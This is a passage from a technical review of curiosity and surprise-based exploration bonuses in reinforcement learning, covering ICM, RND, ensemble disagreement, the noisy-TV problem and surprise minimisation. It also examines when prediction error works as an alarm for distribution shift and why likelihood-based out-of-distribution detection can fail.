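Rewarding learning progress over a single model update worked on CartPoleSwingup and HalfCheetah but worked poorly on the other two tasks. In MountainCar, the model converged so quickly that the bonus became exactly zero before exploration was complete. On the new swimming task, the agent explored too little, so Achiam and Sastry did not try learning progress on the harder SwimmerGather. These control tasks were deterministic, so they could not test the advantage of learning progress in noisy environments.

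Compared with VIME's published results, surprisal was faster on HalfCheetah but more likely to get stuck on CartPoleSwingup, where its median was lower. On SwimmerGather, the two reached about the same median after 1,000 iterations, though surprisal's results varied more. This comparison is weak because VIME's curve came from only two seeds.

The difference in computing time is easier to judge. On a laptop, 15 iterations of HalfCheetah took 1 minute 51 seconds without a bonus, 3 minutes 23 seconds with surprisal, and 6 minutes 21 seconds with VIME. The VIME bonus added about three times as much time as the surprisal bonus because VIME calculates a separate gradient for every transition, whereas surprisal needs only the model's prediction, which a computer can make for many transitions at once.

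Achiam and Sastry then tested whether the tasks required surprise. They gave agents a surprisal bonus from a model that kept its original random weights. Such a bonus favours some transitions over others for arbitrary reasons and never fades. Agents with this bonus failed on most of the tasks but solved MountainCar. Success on MountainCar, including VIME's, therefore does not show that an agent benefited from surprise. On the other tasks, the control strengthens the case that agents rewarded for surprise succeeded because their model learned.

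They also tried four Atari games, with the console's memory as input instead of the screen. The bonuses made no difference in Pong, which TRPO already learned well. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a whole road to score, 6 of 10 runs without a bonus found a reward, compared with 8 using learning progress and all 10 using surprisal. Surprisal also did best in Venture, a game with a large map and few rewards. But in BankHeist, agents using learning progress reached high scores almost 20% sooner than agents without a bonus, while those using surprisal got there 10% sooner.

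### The intrinsic curiosity module

A bonus for errors in predicting images depends heavily on what the model has to predict. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) distinguish between things the agent can control; things it cannot control but that affect it, such as another driver's car; and things it cannot control that do not affect it, such as leaves moving in a breeze. They wanted an encoding of the image that included the agent's own movements and the car but left out the leaves.

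Their intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) learns such a code with three networks. An encoder turns each image s into a code e(s). An inverse model receives the codes from before and after a step and guesses which action the agent took. A forward model receives the first code and the action and predicts the second code. If ê(s′) is that prediction, the bonus is

(η/2) ‖ê(s′) − e(s′)‖²

All three networks train together, with the inverse model's errors counting four times as much as the forward model's. The position of the leaves doesn't help the inverse model predict whether the agent turned left, so training doesn't push the encoder to represent it. But the position of another driver's car often doesn't help with that prediction either, so the encoder might also leave out the car, which Pathak and colleagues want it to represent.

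One test of ICM used a nine-room maze built from the video game Doom, with a reward of 1 for finding a vest. The underlying algorithm was A3C, which runs many copies of the agent in parallel. When the agent started about 270 steps from the vest, A3C without a bonus never learned to find it, while A3C with ICM scored 100%. VIME with TRPO averaged 46%, and TRPO alone averaged 26%. Those two figures came from another group's work with a different underlying algorithm, so comparing them with ICM's score does not isolate the effect of the bonus.

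When agents started 270 steps from the vest, a bonus for errors in predicting pixels worked about as well as ICM. At 350 steps, the pixel version never succeeded, while ICM achieved a perfect score in two of three runs. ICM also kept its perfect score at the shorter distance when white noise covered 40% of the image, but the pixel version did much worse. As a control, other agents received random numbers from several distributions instead of the bonus, and none of them found the vest.

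ICM could also train an agent with no task reward at all. In the platform game Super Mario Bros, such an agent learned to get through more than 30% of the first level, dodging and killing enemies along the way. Dying cuts off access to new parts of the game, so the agent earned a larger bonus by surviving. Its progress stopped at a pit that required a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross.

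Pathak and colleagues then ran this policy on later levels with its weights frozen. It covered an average distance of 711 on the first level, 32 on the second and 319 on the third. The third level has different structures and enemies from the first but a similar daytime appearance, whereas the second is set at night. They suggest the change in appearance caused the failure on the second level. The experiment cannot prove this because the levels differ in more than lighting. Further training with the curiosity bonus, however, raised the distance on the second level to 466.

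The same training on the third level reduced the distance from 319 to 98. The agent could not get past a difficult point and had already learned about everything before it, so the bonus fell almost to zero. With hardly any reward to guide the updates, the policy slowly deteriorated. Pathak and colleagues compare this to boredom. A fading bonus is useful when the task's own reward can take over, but here no other reward replaced it.

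### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues removed the dynamics model altogether. Random network distillation (RND) uses two networks that each turn an observation into a list of numbers. The target network f has random weights that never change. The predictor network f̂ trains to reproduce the target's output on the observations that the agent collects. The bonus for arriving at s′ is

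‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

The target's output has no useful meaning, but the predictor can learn to copy it only on inputs similar to those it has trained on, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar observation. RND measures novelty rather than surprise in the strict sense, because the error does not depend on the previous state or action. The target always gives the same output for a given observation, so this prediction problem has no irreducible noise.

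Burda and colleagues tested the principle on images of handwritten digits. They trained predictors on mixtures of zeros and a second digit, varying the proportions but keeping the total number of images constant. The zeros stood for places the agent had visited often, and the second digit stood for places it had seldom visited. The error on new images of the second digit fell as that digit became more common in training, much as a bonus based on visit counts falls with more visits.

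The test also answers the objection that a perfect learner could copy the target network exactly, which would make its error zero even on images it had never seen. Ordinary training does not generalise that far on digits, though this result is weak evidence of how quickly the error falls on other kinds of data.

The target network cannot adapt to its inputs, so the observations need careful scaling. The method subtracts each input's running mean, divides by its running standard deviation, and limits the result to between −5 and 5. It also divides the bonus by the running standard deviation of the total bonus the agent expects to collect.

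The agent learns separate value estimates for the game's reward and for the bonus, so the two returns can be calculated differently. The game's return ends when the agent loses its last life, but the return from bonuses continues into the next game. Burda and colleagues argue that the agent would otherwise become too cautious. A player who fails a difficult jump towards a secret room may only have to start again, but if the bonus return ended with the game, the agent would treat that failure as the loss of all future discoveries.

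Their main test was Montezuma's Revenge, in which an explorer collects keys and avoids traps in an underground building with 24 rooms on the first level. Rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Each standard run used 1.97 billion frames of play, which would take more than a year on a real console. The underlying algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), and the experimenters compared RND with PPO alone and with a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation. These are the average scores at the end of training on six games with sparse rewards:

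| Game | No bonus | Dynamics-error bonus | RND | Best earlier method | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 2,209 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 3,700 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 15,806 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,380 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,813 | 1,188 |

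RND clearly helped in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Venture, but made little difference in the other three games. In Montezuma's Revenge it beat the average human without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state, which Burda and colleagues believed no earlier method had done. Its best agents often found 22 of the 24 rooms, and one longer run visited all 24 and completed the level, with a best score of 17,500. Agents trained only on RND's bonus still consistently found more than half the rooms.

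The dynamics-error bonus did worse than no bonus in Montezuma's Revenge. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so the model could not predict which room would come next when the agent was at a doorway. The agent earned bonuses by moving back and forth across it. The two bonus methods differed only in their prediction problem, so the comparison supports the experimenters' choice of problem.

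The results also depended on scale and chance. With 1,024 copies of the game running in parallel instead of the usual 128, the average score rose to 10,070. Stadie and colleagues had trained for about one-hundredth as many steps as a standard RND run, so their score of zero in Montezuma's Revenge does not show that their bonus was worse. Burda and colleagues also found that an average over five seeds differed greatly from a later average over ten. They attribute the difference mainly to outliers, since an early choice such as going left or right from the first room can decide the outcome. They could not rule out an effect from changes to their code.

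RND is better at local exploration than at planning. The last room of the first level lies behind two locked doors. There are four keys and six doors, and each key works only once, so the agent has to leave two easier doors closed and give up the immediate reward for opening them. The exploration bonus was rarely enough to make the agent save its keys. Once the agent had collected all the points it could get reliably, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or passed between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stay novel because they are dangerous and hard to reach. In this example, the bonus drew the agent toward dangers that a safety alarm would be meant to help it avoid.

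### Bonuses in 2025 and 2026

*BYOL-Explore* (2022) uses a single prediction error to train the world model and reward the policy. The model predicts codes from an older copy of its own encoder rather than pixels. BYOL-Explore outperformed RND and ICM on the ten Atari games that are hardest to explore.

RND and ICM remain common reference points, though new proposals do not always test against them. Kini, Davay and Polavarapu (2026), in *Deep Intrinsic Surprise-Regularized Control (DISRC)*, define surprise as the distance between the encoding of the current observation and a running average of past encodings. Their formula subtracts a multiple of this distance from the reward, so it penalises the agent for visiting unfamiliar states instead of rewarding it. They describe the method as a way to regulate how strongly the agent learns from each experience.

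Kini and colleagues compared DISRC only with plain DQN, on two small grid worlds. In a task with a locked door, the first successful episode came after 79 attempts with DISRC and 118 without. In a task with lava, it came after 141 with DISRC and 52 without. They report no repeat runs, and the time to a first success can vary a lot by chance, so neither difference is good evidence about the method.

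Researchers also use surprise bonuses to train language models to reason. In this setting, the state is the text so far, an action adds the next piece of text, and the reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The next state is trivial to predict from the current state and action because it is always the old text plus the new piece. A surprise bonus therefore has to measure something other than this prediction error, such as how improbable the text is, whether the answer was unexpectedly correct, or how much the solution differs from others.

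*SuS* (Kashirskiy and Makarov, 2026) adds a bonus called Strategy-aware Surprise to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that generates several solutions to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The bonus has two parts. One compares numerical codes meant to capture the solution strategy before and after the model responds. The other, in the paper's pseudocode, is the gap between the answer's correctness and the probability of success that a predictor had assigned.

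Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model with about 1.5 billion weights, was trained on school-level mathematics problems and tested on 200 others. Pass@1 is the proportion of problems solved in one attempt, and Pass@5 is the proportion solved at least once in five attempts.

| Training method | Pass@1 | Pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a bonus | 12.1% | 37.1% |
| GRPO with a perplexity bonus | 12.1% | 37.1% |
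| GRPO with Strategy-aware Surprise | 14.2% | 46.8% |

The Pass@1 gain is about four problems out of 200. The Pass@5 gain is about 19, which fits Kashirskiy and Makarov's finding that the solutions became more varied. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the generated text is, is the closest measure here to a surprisal bonus, and it brought no improvement. They did not test RND or ICM, and they report no repeat runs.

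It is also unclear which version of the bonus produced the gain, because the paper's descriptions of it cannot all apply to the same experiment. The main text defines the first part of the bonus as similarity between strategies, but the pseudocode defines it as difference, which would reward the opposite behaviour. The list of settings gives the surprise part a weight of zero, yet removing it in a separate test reportedly lowered Pass@1 from 14.2% to 12.5%.

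The pseudocode also applies the bonus only when the answer is correct. In the maze, this would be like rewarding the robot for an unusual route only if it touched the flag. Such a bonus can encourage variety among successful solutions, but it doesn't help a model find its first one.

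## Noise, dull states and other traps for surprise-driven agents

An agent rewarded for prediction error can get stuck wherever the error never falls, as one did when it kept crossing a doorway in Montezuma's Revenge. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which an agent finds a television showing static and watches it forever.

Suppose the robot's maze contains a television that jumps to one of 64 channels at random whenever the robot presses a button. Once the model has learned that all 64 are equally likely, each press has a surprisal of 6 bits. More training can't reduce this, because 6 bits is the entropy of the random switch. A new corridor may start at 10 bits per step, but its surprisal falls towards zero as the model learns. Eventually every corridor gives a smaller bonus than the television, and the robot gets the largest bonus by standing still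 and pressing the button.

### A television in the maze

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested the noisy-TV thought experiment in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They first trained curiosity-driven agents in 54 environments, mostly Atari games. The agents' only reward was the squared error of a model that predicts a code for the next image. In 75% of the Atari games, agents using ICM's type of code scored higher than an agent acting at random. The noisy-TV problem did not show up in these games, so the researchers designed an environment to produce it.

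One experiment used a 3D maze with nine rooms, in which the agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 for reaching it. Without a curiosity bonus, the agent failed to find the goal in every trial. With the bonus, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. The experimenters then added a television and an extra action that changed the channel at random. They tested two ways of encoding observations, one learned as in ICM and one from a fixed random network, and the television drastically slowed learning with both. Some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently when training ran for long enough.

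Burda and colleagues point out that the same trap arises without randomness when the learning algorithm is poor, the model is too simple, or the observations leave out something important. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) gives the example of a robot arm handling a bunch of keys. The keys obey ordinary physics, but where each one will end up is so hard to predict that the robot could keep playing with them and ignore everything else on the table.

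### Learning progress and controllable features

Schmidhuber proposed the first remedy, which was to reward the agent for improving its predictions. This works for the 64-channel television because a model that already knows the odds cannot improve. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes a version called Learning Progress Monitoring, inspired by evidence that people monitor their learning progress as they explore. The paper still describes robust exploration near noisy televisions as an open problem.

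A bonus for learning progress can also vanish too early, as Achiam and Sastry found in MountainCar. The bonus is zero when the model has mastered a task, but also when it is making no progress on it. In their paper on RND, Burda and colleagues add that these methods tend to require a lot of computation and to be hard to scale up.

ICM's learned features leave out noise unrelated to the agent's actions, but this protection fails when the agent can change a TV's picture with a remote control. A changed picture is good evidence that the agent pressed the button, so training the inverse model pushes the encoder to represent the picture, which the forward model then cannot predict. Pathak and colleagues acknowledge that such features fail when the agent causes the noise, and the slow learning in the nine-room maze supports this.

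### Subtracting the expected noise

A model can also learn how large its errors usually are. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, train a network to output both a prediction ŝⱼ and a variance σ̂ⱼ² for each of the D coordinates of the next state. The bonus is

(1/D) Σⱼ [(s′ⱼ − ŝⱼ)² − η σ̂ⱼ²]

where η sets how much of the expected noise to subtract. If the robot's footholds on gravel vary with a standard deviation of 3 cm, an accurate model has an average squared error of 9 and also predicts a variance of 9. With η = 1, the average bonus is zero, the same as on a laboratory floor that the model knows well. A surprisal bonus would still pay more for walking on gravel, because surprisal includes the entropy.

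The first test used pairs of images of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 was always followed by the same image, while an image of a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. A network trained on squared error alone kept giving a much larger bonus for the unpredictable pairs. With the subtraction, both kinds of pair eventually earned the same bonus.

They then placed an agent in grid worlds with four or six rooms and counted how many different states it visited. Plain prediction error and the corrected bonus worked about equally well without a television. When they added a television that the agent could control, only the corrected bonus led to significant exploration.

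The correction depends on how well the network distinguishes noise from its own failure to learn. If it treats the keys as random, the bonus disappears even though a better model could predict them. Mavor-Parker and colleagues would have preferred to directly measure the uncertainty that comes from incomplete learning, but they consider that an unsolved problem for high-dimensional data such as images.

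### Disagreement among several models

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta estimate ignorance by training several models and comparing their predictions. They use an ensemble of five dynamics models, each with different initial weights and a different random sample of the agent's experience. If f_θ(s, a) is one model's prediction, the bonus is the variance across the ensemble:

bonus = E_θ[‖f_θ(s, a) − E_θ[f_θ(s, a)]‖²]

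where E_θ is an average over the models. In familiar places, all the models have had enough data to learn the same answer, so the variance is small. In new places, their predictions depend more on their different starting weights and samples, so the variance is larger.

Noise has no lasting effect on this measure. Suppose an action moves an object to position 0 or position 10 with equal probability. Early in training, three models might predict positions 2, 5 and 8, which have a variance of 6. With enough data, all three learn to predict the mean, 5, because that minimises their squared error. The variance is then zero, even though every prediction still misses by 5, a squared error of 25.

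Disagreement fell almost to zero for both kinds of pair on the digit task that Mavor-Parker and colleagues later adapted. Pathak and colleagues also tested disagreement in a replica of the nine-room maze. It did about as well as prediction error when the maze had no television, and better when the maze had a television with a remote control. It also did better than earlier methods on Atari games in which the console randomly repeated the agent's previous action, although it started slightly more slowly in Pong.

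A control that rewarded the variance of the models' errors, instead of the variance of their predictions, worked significantly worse. In the example above, if the object lands at 5, models that predict 2 and 8 have errors of the same size even though they disagree about where it will go.

The disagreement formula does not contain the next state s′, so an agent can calculate the bonus before it acts. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) uses this to plan exploration with a world model, treating disagreement as an approximation to expected information gain. Pathak and colleagues used disagreement to train a robot arm's policy directly, by calculating how a small change in the action would change the bonus. After 700 interactions, 67% of the arm's actions touched objects it had not trained on, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for a policy trained on prediction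 error. The disagreement and prediction-error policies differed in both bonus and training method, so the comparison does not show how much disagreement alone contributed.

*Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (2022) multiplies prediction error by the variance of an ensemble's predictions, so an error that remains after the models have converged on the same prediction produces no exploration bonus.

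The models in an ensemble can agree closely and still be wrong if they share the same error. Mavor-Parker and colleagues divide expected squared error into noise, bias and variance. Variance measures how much the prediction depends on which data the model was trained on, and ensemble disagreement estimates it. Bias is the error that remains in the average prediction, for example because every model is too simple in the same way, and disagreement does not measure it.

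### RND and the novelty of a surprise

RND should cope with a television that has 64 channels, because its target network is fixed and the predictor can learn the correct output for all 64 pictures. But *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization* (2024) describes a television that never shows the same image twice, so it keeps triggering the novelty reward. The paper's own bonus uses errors in the agent's estimates of future return, so random pictures affect the bonus only if they affect that return.

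Le, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Surprise*, tested a noisy television in a 3D maze with a random layout. The agent carried the television and could watch it at any time, seeing a new image of white noise each time. Its task was to find a red box for a reward of 1. Neither RND nor ensemble disagreement beat an agent with no bonus.

The result for disagreement seems to conflict with the earlier maze experiment. This may be because each new noise image is also a new input for the next prediction. The models can agree on the mean only if they generalise to images they have never seen, which may take a lot of data.

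Le and colleagues propose rewarding the novelty of the surprise instead of its size. They start with an existing predictor such as RND and treat its error as a list of numbers, u, instead of reducing it to a single total. Their surprise memory then works in two stages. A short-term memory holds the last 128 surprises from the current attempt and combines them into the closest match it can find, uᵉ. An autoencoder, which keeps learning across attempts, tries to reconstruct the pair q = [uᵉ, u]. If its reconstruction is q̃, the bonus is

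‖q̃ − q‖

A large error that recurs in the same form becomes easy for the autoencoder to reconstruct, so its bonus shrinks. Static does not repeat exactly, but Le and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder can learn to pass random patterns through to its output. They also prove that, under their assumptions, surprises vary no more than observations in any coordinate, which should make the surprises easier to learn.

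In the maze with the portable television, RND with surprise memory achieved an average return of about 0.9 over five runs. This was around 25% better than RND alone, but only slightly better than the 0.85 achieved by the agent with no bonus. The agent watched television less often with the memory than without it. But in selected moments from one attempt, watching static still earned a higher bonus than seeing the red box. The autoencoder probably cannot copy arbitrary noise exactly, because its hidden layer has only 32 units.

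The memory made a larger difference in three grid worlds without a television. These are the average returns after 10 million training steps:

| Task | No bonus | RND | RND with memory | ICM | ICM with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key and open a door | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Avoid moving obstacles | −0.27 | −0.14 | 0.71 | −0.28 | 0.44 |
| Cross a room containing lava | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.85 |

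In the lava task, the agent did worse with either surprise bonus, RND or ICM, than with none. Le and colleagues attribute this to states near the lava that are hard to predict and often lead to death. Results varied widely between runs, especially for the agents without the memory. Adding the memory to RND almost eliminated the drop in performance, and adding it to ICM produced the best score.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the memory raised RND's average score from 2,475 to 5,187 after 50 million frames, but it made no difference in Freeway. The memory seems to help most where an agent keeps encountering similar prediction errors, and it helps only modestly against pure static.

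### Rewarding low surprise

SMiRL, short for Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning, reverses the objective and rewards the agent for keeping its surroundings familiar. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, describe its reward as

r = log p_θ(s′)

where p_θ is a simple probability distribution fitted to the states that the agent has visited so far in the current attempt. This measures how familiar the state is, instead of how accurately a dynamics model predicted it. For example, if a square on a game board has been empty 90% of the time, finding it empty contributes log 0.9, or −0.11, to the reward. Finding it full contributes log 0.1, or −2.30. The agent also receives the fitted distribution as an input, because the reward for a state depends on what has happened so far.

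SMiRL draws on the free energy principle, a theory from neuroscience that intelligent organisms control their environments to reduce the entropy they experience. In a chaotic world, an agent that does nothing keeps encountering unfamiliar states, so it gets more reward by preventing the disorder. In Tetris, the board soon fills with irregular piles if the agent does nothing, but clearing rows keeps it similar to how it looked before. Hugessen and colleagues found that surprise minimisation trained agents to survive Tetris better than the game's own reward did.

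They also built a game in which an agent can catch butterflies that fly at random. Each free butterfly keeps changing the picture, so an agent trained to minimise surprise learned to catch them, while one trained to maximise it learned to leave them alone.

In a quiet world, the same reward encourages inactivity. The agent in Hugessen and colleagues' maze was the only thing that moved, so it learned to keep every state the same by standing still. This is called the dark room problem, because an agent rewarded for avoiding surprise could collect reward by staying in a dark, silent room. The surprise-maximising agent explored the maze and found the goal.

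### Choosing between high and low surprise

Hugessen and colleagues wanted an agent that could learn which objective suited its environment. They treat the choice as a two-armed bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of two options and learns which works better. Before each attempt, the bandit algorithm chooses whether to reward the agent for high or low surprise. It adds a bonus for options it has tried less often, so it doesn't settle on one too soon.

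The bandit never sees the task's reward. After attempt m, it receives the feedback

f_m = |H_m − H_rand| / H_rand

where H_m is the entropy of the states the agent visited and H_rand is the average for an agent acting at random. If H_rand is 10 nats, a surprise-minimising agent that reaches 9 earns feedback of 0.1, while a surprise-maximising agent that reaches 15 earns 0.5. The bandit would then favour maximising surprise. The reasoning is that an agent that changes the entropy substantially must have some control over its environment.

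Each experiment used five random seeds. In the games designed for the study and in Tetris, the adaptive agent made these choices:

| Game | Objective that helps with the task | Adaptive agent's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | High surprise | High surprise | Consistently found the goal |
| Tetris | Low surprise | Low surprise | Consistently survived the game |
| Butterflies, large map | Low surprise | Low surprise | Caught more than half the butterflies |
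| Butterflies, small map | Low surprise | High surprise | Learned to avoid butterflies |

The bandit rewards behaviour that differs from random behaviour, even when random behaviour does well at the task. This weakness in the feedback appeared on the small map, where an agent moving at random already caught most of the butterflies, so catching them did not change the entropy much more than avoiding them did. The same thing happened on the large map when the experimenters filled it with butterflies.

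On simplified versions of five Atari games, the adaptive agent reliably chose the objective that changed entropy more. In Freeway, it scored about as well as an agent trained on the game's reward, and it did well in Breakout too. In Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix, entropy had little to do with the score. On the original, image-based Freeway, the agent that always minimised surprise scored zero, while the adaptive agent scored slightly higher than one that always maximised surprise, but lower than one trained on the game's reward.

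Hugessen and colleagues did not test their adaptive agent with a noisy television. An agent with a remote control could greatly increase the entropy of what it sees by constantly changing channels. This would register in the bandit's feedback as control over the environment, so the adaptive agent might well learn to keep changing channels.

### Noise or ignorance

In their RND paper, Burda and colleagues list four possible reasons for a large prediction error: the model has seen too few similar examples, the outcome is random, the model lacks the information or capacity to predict it, or training failed to find the model's best parameters. Only the first makes prediction error useful for exploration, but the causes usually occur together.

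A deployed robot faces the same ambiguity. If its foot lands 3 cm from the predicted position, the robot might be on gravel, which the policy learned to handle during training, or on a surface it has never encountered. It should probably keep walking on the gravel but may need to slow down on the unfamiliar surface.

The robot needs more than the size of the error to tell these cases apart. Even with fixed weights, it can compare the error with the model's predicted variance or check whether the models in an ensemble disagree. Both checks can fail on the unfamiliar surface, because the variance estimate comes from a network trained on other surfaces and the ensemble's models may all make the same mistake.

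## When prediction error rises under distribution shift, and when it does not

The argument for using prediction error as a warning of distribution shift starts from two claims. The first, that a model trained alongside the policy predicts well in familiar situations, holds only on average. The second, that the model's error rises when the situation changes, is false in general but true under some extra assumptions.

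### From a bonus to an alarm

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* notes that researchers who measure uncertainty in reinforcement learning mostly want either to encourage exploration or to avoid uncertain situations. The same prediction error can be used for both, but its success at encouraging exploration is weak evidence that it will warn of distribution shift.

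During training, a large error is temporary because the model learns from it. A deployed model with frozen weights does not learn, so if the robot moves permanently to a carpeted building, its errors on carpet will be as large in the tenth hour as on the first step. The alarm therefore continues as long as a danger lasts, but it also continues when the change turns out to be harmless.

A bonus is mainly used to rank places. If every error doubled, dividing by a running standard deviation, as RND does, would cancel the doubling, and the robot would still head for the same corridor. An alarm needs an absolute level, because it has to go off when an error is too high. With a running scale, the large errors on the carpet would eventually count as normal, and the alarm would stop going off.

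High prediction error should also make a deployed robot more cautious, whereas it attracts an explorer. Burda and colleagues plotted RND's bonus over one episode of Montezuma's Revenge. It spiked when the agent lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy, got past an obstacle or picked up an object, and the largest spike came when the agent reached a torch for the first time. All of these events are useful to an explorer, but an alarm based on the same score would have reacted more strongly to the torch than to the deaths. The smaller spikes came at rare events that the agent had already experienced several times, so error can also be high in situations the agent has met before.

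Wide exploration also increases the range of situations that the model predicts well. If a robot sought out slips and falls during training, its model will predict them well. The alarm may then not go off during a fall, whether or not the policy has learned to recover from one.

### Surprisal in a changed world

Let P be the dynamics during training and Q the dynamics after a change. The identity that splits average surprisal into noise and model error also holds when the outcomes come from Q:

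E_Q[−log P_φ] = H(Q) + D_KL(Q‖P_φ)

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, use this version to explain why a model can find new data less surprising than the data it trained on. Subtracting the training average gives the change in surprisal:

[H(Q) − H(P)] + [D_KL(Q‖P_φ) − D_KL(P‖P_φ)]

If the model was accurate in training, the second bracket is positive for any real change in the dynamics. The first bracket is negative if the new environment is less noisy than the old one. Average surprisal falls when the drop in noise is larger than the rise in model error.

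Suppose the robot's model predicts where a foot will land along its path. Set the predicted landing point to 0 and measure distance in units of the usual scatter, so that the model's prediction is a standard normal distribution. If the real landing points have mean m and standard deviation s, the average surprisal in nats is

½ log 2π + (m² + s²)/2

| Landing points after the change | H(Q) | KL divergence | Average surprisal |
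|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (m = 0, s = 1) | 1.419 | 0 | 1.419 |
| Further ahead (m = 1, s = 1) | 1.419 | 0.500 | 1.919 |
| Slightly ahead, half the scatter (m = 0.5, s = 0.5) | 0.726 | 0.443 | 1.169 |
| Slightly ahead, a little less scatter (m = 0.6, s = 0.8) | 1.196 | 0.223 | 1.419 |

The second row is the case an alarm is designed to catch. In the third row, the model is almost as wrong as in the second, but surprisal falls below its normal level. This could happen if the robot trained on loose gravel and then walked onto a rubber mat, where its feet land consistently but always a little too far ahead. In the fourth row, surprisal doesn't change, because the formula depends only on m² + s², and any combination for which that sum is 1 gives the same average surprisal as the training data. Since the model's variance is fixed, squared error behaves the same way.

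Averaging over more steps makes the error in the third row more consistent. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to show that the shifted data will look more familiar than the training data with probability at least 1 − v/g², where g is the gap between the two averages and v is the sum of their variances. For single steps in the third row, v/g² is 9.5, so the bound is negative and gives no information. If a monitor compares averages over 100 independent steps, v is 100 times smaller and the probability is at least 90%.

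The average also depends on where the robot goes. Suppose its model is perfect, with a standard deviation of 1 cm on the laboratory floor and 3 cm on gravel. Average surprisal is 1.42 nats per step on the floor and 2.52 on gravel, so a robot that divides its time equally between them averages 1.97. If it starts walking only on gravel, the average rises by 0.55 nats, even though the model is still perfect on both surfaces.

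### Changes that leave the error flat

Prediction error can also miss a change because the model generalises correctly. If the model learned how slopes of up to 10 degrees affect the robot's stride, it may predict the stride on a 15-degree slope just as well, so the error does not rise even though the slope is outside the training distribution. The policy is a separate network and may not extrapolate as well. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out a similar conflict between generalising and detecting shift in image classifiers. Engineers design classifiers to give the same answer when an object moves across the picture or the lighting changes, so their outputs are poorly suited to detecting such changes.

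A change that affects only the reward, such as moving the flag in the maze, does not affect a dynamics model's prediction errors. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection* excludes this case by assuming that each state has the same reward in deployment as in training. A world model that also predicts reward could detect the change, but only if the deployed robot can still measure its reward.

The model's features may also discard whatever changed. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and tested whether its internal features could reveal that pictures of dogs were new. The AUROC was only 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random abnormal case above a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier had learned to distinguish cats from trucks, which did not require features that distinguish cats from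 dogs. A robot with an encoder like ICM's could miss changes in the same way, because its model cannot make an error about anything the encoder discards.

A better scoring method cannot recover information that the features lack. Li and colleagues also trained a classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones in advance. Even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult test was more than 5 percentage points below perfect.

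Prediction error may not rise because the policy never visits the changed part of the world. If a corridor floods but the robot's route does not pass through it, the monitor receives no evidence of the flood. This is harmless until the route changes, but a low error shows only that the world is still predictable along the robot's current route.

Finally, a change may show up only across several steps. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) give the example of dust on a camera lens, which causes a run of similar errors instead of random ones. They imitated this with noise that was independent from step to step until a random moment, when each value began to depend on earlier ones. The overall size of the noise stayed the same.

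A model trained on independent noise predicts the same spread at every step. Suppose successive values then acquire a correlation of 0.95, while the noise keeps a standard deviation of 1. Someone who knew about the correlation could predict the next value much better, so the entropy of that value given the previous ones falls by 1.16 nats. The KL divergence from the model rises by the same amount, so the average surprisal doesn't change. A detector based on one-step prediction errors did no better than chance in Nasvytis and colleagues' simplest test, where the agent received only the noise. Its AUROC was 0.51 or 0.50, depending on the pattern.

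### Likelihood failures in image models

The best-known evidence that surprisal can fall on unfamiliar data comes from image models. In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues reported that models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihood (lower surprisal) to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Models trained on pictures of clothing did the same for handwritten digits. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem stress that the effect runs in only one direction, with the simpler images always receiving the higher likelihood. Images of a single uniform colour also received very high likelihoods.

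These failures were large. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) cites AUROC values below 0.1 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, which means that in more than nine out of ten random pairs, the unfamiliar image was scored as more familiar than the familiar one.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem attribute the failures to differences in entropy. Images of house numbers vary less than photographs of animals and vehicles, so their entropy, H(Q), is lower than that of the photographs, H(P), as in the third row of the table of landing points.

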